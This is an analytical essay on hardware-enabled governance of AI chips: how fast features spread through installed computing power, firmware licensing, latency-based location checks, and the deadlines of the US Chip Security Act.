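If only a fraction p of new computing power has the feature, the feature's share of the installed base is p × (1 − G⁻ᵗ), which cannot exceed p. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia accounts for just over 60% of all AI computing power, and Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. If Nvidia added the feature alone and kept 60% of new sales, the feature would reach 50% of the installed base after two years and then level off near 60%. Reaching 90% would require almost every maker to take part.

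Custom accelerators make this harder because each family has its own architecture and freeze date. Shipments are also growing fast. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Suppose Nvidia, with 60% of new computing power, starts first, makers with another 30% start a year later, and the last 10% start three years after Nvidia. At G = 2.5, the feature's share after two years is 68%, compared with 84% if all makers start together, and it reaches 90% after 3.7 years instead of 2.5.

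Building governance features into a part that many accelerators share would reduce this problem. All leading accelerators use HBM, for example, so a guarantee processor inside the memory could serve several accelerator makers. Today's HBM has little or no programmable compute, although memory companies are trying to add it. NICs are another shared part. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the variety of chip designs and networks as a reason to prefer adaptable mechanisms.

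Chipmakers also keep selling old models after a new one arrives. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* shows Nvidia's Blackwell chips largely displacing the H100 and H200 within a year. If the feature's share of new sales rose steadily from zero to 100% over its first year, its share of the installed base at the end of that year would be 35% instead of 60%. It would reach 90% after about three years, a delay of roughly six months.

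Retiring old chips shortens this time, but only slightly while growth is fast. If owners retire 10% of the old chips each year and the installed base still grows 2.5-fold annually, the feature reaches 90% of installed chips after 2.25 years, three months sooner than without retirement. If the base grows only 1.5-fold, retirement brings that point forward by 14 months. Owners may also keep old accelerators longer than expected during a shortage, or sell them to someone who can keep running them.

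The most important limit is that the number of old chips stays the same even as their share shrinks. Epoch AI counted AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. If all new chips had contained the feature from then on, these older chips would have made up 10% of the installed base after 2.5 years, but they could still have done as much work as before. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, so the old chips could form more than 900 clusters with that much computing power.

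Whether this matters depends on the rule. If a government wants to oversee only the most advanced models, and training those takes a large part of the newest hardware, old chips gradually stop mattering. If it is worried about a dangerous ability that takes a fixed amount of computation, old chips remain just as useful, and may become more useful as researchers find ways to train the same model with less computation. An agreement to control such an ability would need retrofits, inspections or a register of old accelerators, however widely the new feature had spread.

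Firmware avoids most of these difficulties because it can reach chips already in use. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the security hardware for Petrie's license scheme. At the end of 2024, chips older than Hopper made up 23% of Nvidia's installed computing power. If that total has grown 2.5-fold a year since then, their share is less than 4% at the end of 2026. So if the newer generations kept the H100's security hardware, a firmware feature could in principle cover about 96% of the total.

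However, chip owners would have to install the firmware update. Meta can update the firmware on all its MTIA chips within hours in an emergency, but it has a reason to do so. For owners who don't want the restriction, Petrie suggests requiring the update by law or making it a condition for a warranty or easier access to future exports.

### How much faster chip design helps

New chips now come out more often than when CNAS made its estimate in January 2024, and companies are designing some of them faster. These changes make the first chip with a new feature arrive sooner, but don't affect how quickly the installed base grows afterward.

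Suppose engineers need 12 months to design a feature, or six if AI tools halve that time. The average wait for a design freeze is half the time between releases.

| Stage | Two-year cadence (months) | Yearly cadence (months) | Yearly cadence, faster design (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the feature | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Average wait for a design freeze | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Freeze to deployment | 18 | 18 | 18 |
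| Spread to 90% at G = 2.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 66 | 60 |

Together, the two improvements shorten the six-year timeline by a year. If the installed base doubled each year instead of growing 2.5-fold, the new chips would take 40 months to spread through it instead of 30, and nearly all of that saving would disappear.

Yearly releases may also help less than they appear to in the table. A change deep in the main die might not fit into one of Nvidia's Ultra upgrades and would then have to wait for the next architecture. A separate chiplet or a change to the circuit board would be easier to add to an upgrade. Companies such as Meta, which plan to replace one chiplet at a time, may be able to make such additions more often.

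A guarantee processor is otherwise well suited to faster design tools, because it can be small enough for engineers to check by mathematical proof and they can start from open-source security designs such as OpenTitan. But someone outside the company still has to test whether the finished hardware is secure, and the parties to an agreement have to trust the result. A nine-month tape-out like OpenAI's doesn't shorten any of that work. CNAS recommends government testing programs and public prizes for finding weaknesses.

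### Installing a feature before anyone needs it

Because most of the delay comes after the decision to add a feature, CNAS argues for building the hardware in early, even if nobody uses it at first. A government could then turn it on when a need arose, instead of starting a process that takes years. O'Gara and colleagues similarly write that, with such long lead times, research "cannot be purely reactive", and that engineers should develop tools that governments and AI companies can later decide whether to use.

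Starting early also limits how much computing power will never have the feature, because every accelerator installed before the first suitable chip ships lacks it. If installed computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it is 6.25 times as large after a two-year lead time and 15.6 times as large after three years. Starting a year sooner therefore leaves 60% less computing power without the feature, although the share that has it still takes 2.5 years from the first shipment to reach 90%.

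The extra silicon may cost little. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each of which would check for permission to operate. According to Ansari, 10,000 blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100. A complete flexHEG system also needs an enclosure and support for cooling and repairs. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% in typical conditions, and 5% if regulations required it. An increase equal to 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 would cost its customers nearly $1.2 billion, and the features might stay switched off.

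Nobody knows exactly which rules a future agreement will contain, so engineers could build the wrong feature. FlexHEG reduces this risk by keeping the rules in updatable code. But the hardware still determines what the guarantee processor can monitor and whether it can stop the accelerator, so an update can't add a missing connection to memory.

A dormant feature also gets less testing than one in daily use. If a fault appears only when governments activate the feature, a respin can fix future chips but not the millions already installed. Chip companies could lower that risk by running the feature all the time on a small number of their own accelerators and by keeping as much of it as possible in firmware.

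Buyers' trust may be harder to win. A foreign customer has good reason to worry about a dormant control that another government could activate, and Ansari lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to this kind of governance. Publishing the design and requiring several parties to approve each update would help, but only if customers could check that the chips they received matched the published design.

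Even with willing buyers, governments would need to know who owned the accelerators, decide who could issue licenses, and arrange inspections before activation. They could do most of this while the feature was spreading. In the illustration with a yearly cadence and ordinary design speed, if work began in January 2027, the first chips with the feature would reach data centers around January 2030, and chips with the feature would make up 90% of the installed base by mid-2032. If a government waited until mid-2032 to ask for the feature, the share would reach 90% around the end of 2037.

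## The Chip Security Act and what its deadlines allow

The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress is negotiating in December 2026, would require companies to have a mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted their exported AI chips to a restricted country such as China. The requirement would start within a year of enactment, which is too soon for a newly designed circuit, so at first companies would have to rely on inspections, written assurances, or software and firmware for existing chips.

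### From 180 days to one year

The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to impose the requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft revision from July of that year, extended this to one year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", so that a company could comply without adding anything to the chip. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a later version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) keeps the one-year limit, but also requires the Secretary to tell Congress after 210 days which mechanisms the department plans to propose, and to publish proposed rules after 270 days.

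Both texts restrict the Secretary to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", meaning the day the bill becomes law. Read literally, the phrase excludes a technique that engineers only get working in the year between enactment and the start of the requirement.

The requirement would cover data center accelerators and computers that already fall under export controls, but not CPUs, network switch chips or anything inside the United States. An accelerator already abroad when the requirement takes effect would be covered only if someone re-exported it or transferred it within that foreign country.

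The bill is now close to passing. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported in July that senior senators would add it and two other chip bills to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The House passed its own version on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three chip bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval needed.

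Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so the bill will probably become law soon. But both chambers still have to vote on the final text, which negotiators had not published by December 4, and the deadlines could change again. The table uses the deadlines in Huizenga's version and assumes the president signs the bill on December 31, 2026. The last column lists hardware work that takes about as long as each deadline allows.

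| Step | Time limit | Date | Comparable hardware work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement starts (May 2025 version) | 180 days | June 29, 2027 | Fabricating and packaging a finished design |
| Report names the planned mechanisms | 210 days | July 29, 2027 | A full respin, up to tested samples |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 27, 2027 | Jalapeño's nine months from first RTL to tape-out |
| Requirement starts and final rule is due | 1 year | December 31, 2027 | Designing a new feature, without the chip to put it in |
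| First study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 31, 2028 | The fast version of the hypothetical 3 nm program |
| Last date to require what that study recommends | 4 years | December 31, 2030 | A year of feature design, then an ordinary three-year program |

### Why one year rules out a new circuit

The legal deadline applies when a chip is exported, slightly before it would start running in a data center. In the hypothetical 3 nm schedule, the design is frozen three months before tape-out, and the first production chips leave packaging 16 months after the freeze. The design of a chip finished on December 31, 2027 would therefore have been frozen around the end of August 2026, four months before the bill could become law.

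Taking more risk doesn't save enough time. If the company started production wafers as soon as first silicon arrived, without waiting for bring-up, it would still need 13 months. Faster design tools don't help either, because this calculation already assumes the new feature is finished on the day the president signs the bill.

A respin of an existing chip comes closest to meeting the deadline. On the same schedule, getting from the corrected design to finished production chips takes 11 months, which leaves one month to design the security circuit, verify it and fit it into a finished layout. A company might manage a trivial change in that time, but a circuit that has to withstand tampering takes more work. The company would also have to start before the government had published even its proposed rules.

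Those rules are due 95 days before the requirement starts, which is less than the 14 to 20 weeks that wafers on an advanced process usually take to make. A company that waited for the rules could not change even the chips it was about to manufacture. The final rule and the requirement share a deadline, so both could arrive on the same day.

Huizenga's version largely accepts this. It lists three accepted kinds of mechanism, none of which needs a new chip, and lets the Secretary approve others:

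- **Inspections.** Auditors periodically visit the approved site and count the chips. This takes staff and access, and no engineering.
- **Attestations.** A company with its headquarters in the United States, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, confirms that it can account for every chip. A US company must also keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A US cloud company could probably do this for its own data centers abroad.
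- **Location checks.** Software or firmware on the chip answers a message from a trusted server, and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip is.

The Secretary can set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a trusted operator might only have to sign a statement, while a new operator in a smuggling hub might have to run location checks. The text also states that it doesn't direct the Secretary to mandate a location mechanism "that requires physical changes to hardware". This wording is more precise than the July 2025 draft's broader term, "hardware-based", because even a software check depends on security hardware inside the chip.

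### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check starts with a server at a known place, called a landmark, sending the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends the result back. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

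Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A reply that arrives after 5 milliseconds has come from at most 500 kilometers away, or 750 if part of the route used radio, which is faster. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, because the southern coast is about 2,000 kilometers away and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

Someone trying to deceive the server can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away, because congestion, an indirect cable route or a busy chip can also add time. Operators can reduce this problem by placing landmarks near large data centers, and measurements from several landmarks narrow the area further. The result is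 usually precise enough to identify a country, the level of detail that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes.

The check needs a unique key stored where the owner can't easily read it, circuits or firmware that can sign with it, and a way to confirm that nobody has altered the firmware. Recent data center accelerators already have features of this kind. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill and a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. According to Tom's Hardware, two sources also told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its TPUs in a similar way across all its data centers.

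The check is secure only if the key stays inside the chip, because anyone who copied it out could have another machine answer from an approved location. The check also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent accelerators in Malaysia without moving them, which is why the Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access in November.

### The dispute over feasibility

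In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that when he discussed the technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they never put this in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview). Foster has an obvious interest in the safeguards being seen as feasible, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

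According to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the Chip Security Act, Nvidia has described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop", and working prototypes run on its H100 chips. The chips already report data such as temperature and power use, so the center argues that adding location would require little technical change.

Nvidia has since built such a tool. In December 2025 it announced software that has no kill switch and lets data center customers see where their GPUs are, Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported. Customers could choose whether to use it. Nvidia made the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

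On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI computing power. The tool will verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

The tool went from announcement to general release in five months and to its first compulsory use in less than 12. This is the best available evidence on the one-year deadline because it comes from a real product rather than an estimate. The timing also fits Petrie's best case of 12 months for new firmware. But Nvidia must have worked on the software before announcing it, and announcing a requirement doesn't ensure that every customer complies.

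The tool's reach is still small. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026). At the current rate of Vera Rubin shipments, Nvidia ships that many new GPUs in about six weeks.

Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board reinstated as chief executive on November 23, defended the company before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), describes Fleet Intelligence as already "developed and deployed" to help detect and prevent smuggling. The testimony doesn't address the bill's deadlines, but it weakens any industry argument that a software check can't be ready within a year. Huang also said that no company could stop smuggling alone, and told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips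 (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Catching smugglers with the tool is harder than locating chips, because smugglers will disconnect it. A location check is therefore most useful if exporters follow up when a chip stops responding, first with a call and then with a visit. The industry's concern about scale is most reasonable when it comes to this follow-up work. If a company had a million chips abroad and 1% failed to respond each month because of repairs, network faults or secure sites with no internet connection, it would have 10,000 cases a month to explain. Huizenga's version accounts for this by directing the Secretary to allow reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before a company has to report a failure.

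### The earliest chips the second stage could reach

The bill's second stage allows for new hardware. Within two years of enactment, and then annually for three more years, the Secretary must study whether to strengthen the first mechanisms. Each study covers ways to prevent tampering, their cost, their effect on performance and any new weaknesses they might introduce. The Secretary then has up to two years to require the improvements.

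The second stage has become weaker since 2025. Under the July 2025 draft, the Secretary "shall" require any mechanism that a study finds appropriate, but under Huizenga's version the Secretary "may" do so. Earlier wording also called for studies of ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how illegally acquired chips function. The June 2026 text names neither, although it lets the Secretary study other methods. Workload verification is the main purpose of flexHEG, so even a successful second stage might produce only better protection against tampering.

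Which chip could be the first to contain a new circuit depends on when the study ends and how much design work is left. Suppose Nvidia releases a chip every September and freezes each design 18 months earlier, in March of the previous year. The table compares a circuit that is ready when the study ends with one that takes another 12 months to design.

| Study finished | Last date to require the feature | First release, feature ready | First release, 12 months of design |
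|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 (a year early) | December 2029 | September 2029 | September 2030 |
| December 2028 (first deadline) | December 2030 | September 2030 | September 2031 |
| December 2031 (last study) | December 2033 | September 2033 | September 2034 |

If the Secretary uses all the time allowed for the first study, the earliest possible generation is the one due in 2030, two years after Feynman. A feature that still had to be designed would miss the March 2029 freeze and appear in 2031, nine months after the last date the Secretary could start requiring it. If Nvidia keeps alternating between new architectures and upgrades, the 2031 chip will be an upgrade, and a deep change to the main die might have to wait until 2032.

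The two-year limit therefore allows enough time for a finished design, but not for a new one unless chip companies begin work before the study ends. Starting early is risky because the Secretary might choose something else or nothing. An open design that several companies could adopt would reduce the losses from a wrong guess.

Under a hardware requirement, companies could no longer export older chip models still on sale unless the Secretary accepted another mechanism for them. The June text permits this exception by letting companies implement additional mechanisms in other ways.

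Some stronger measures could come sooner through firmware. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs and block a chip from connecting until its license is verified, much as in Petrie's licensing scheme. Such a measure would need its own legislation or a Secretary willing to require it, since Huizenga's version doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or anything else that could limit what a chip does.

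### Too short, or too long?

According to the Center for AI Safety, trade associations argue that the technology needs years of further review and should first be validated "at a global deployment scale". The organization replies that nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. That is a fair answer to a demand for proof in advance, but there is still reason to test. A faulty firmware update could disable expensive machines in many countries at once, and badly designed location software could give attackers a new way in.

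A phased start would address much of this concern. The Secretary could begin with inspections and attestations everywhere, and require location checks first where smuggling is most common. Companies would also have more notice than the proposed rules suggest. The report due after 210 days must name the planned mechanisms, which leaves 155 days before the requirement starts, about as long as Fleet Intelligence took from announcement to general release. For companies without such a tool, that would still be little time. The Secretary can waive the requirements, but only for reasons that include an undue burden on US competitiveness, so an engineering delay alone wouldn't justify a waiver.

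Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes the opposite complaint, that some of the deadlines are longer than the time left before AI becomes dangerous. Rehman gives the best reply to this too, which is that the deadlines are upper limits and the Commerce Department could act well before they expire. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

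For the first stage, Rehman's criticism is stronger than the industry's, because inspections and attestations need no development and Nvidia already has location software in use. A later deadline would also let more computing power leave the country before the requirement starts. If total installed computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises by 57% in 180 days and by 150% in a year. Assuming that exports stay a constant share of sales, moving the deadline from 180 days to one year would let out about 2.6 times as much.

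A shorter deadline would help less in the second stage because it can't speed up manufacturing. If Congress scheduled the first study a year earlier, new circuits could arrive a year sooner, in 2029 or 2030. If it kept the study date but cut the time for companies to comply from two years to one, even a feature ready on the day the study ended would miss the deadline by nine months.
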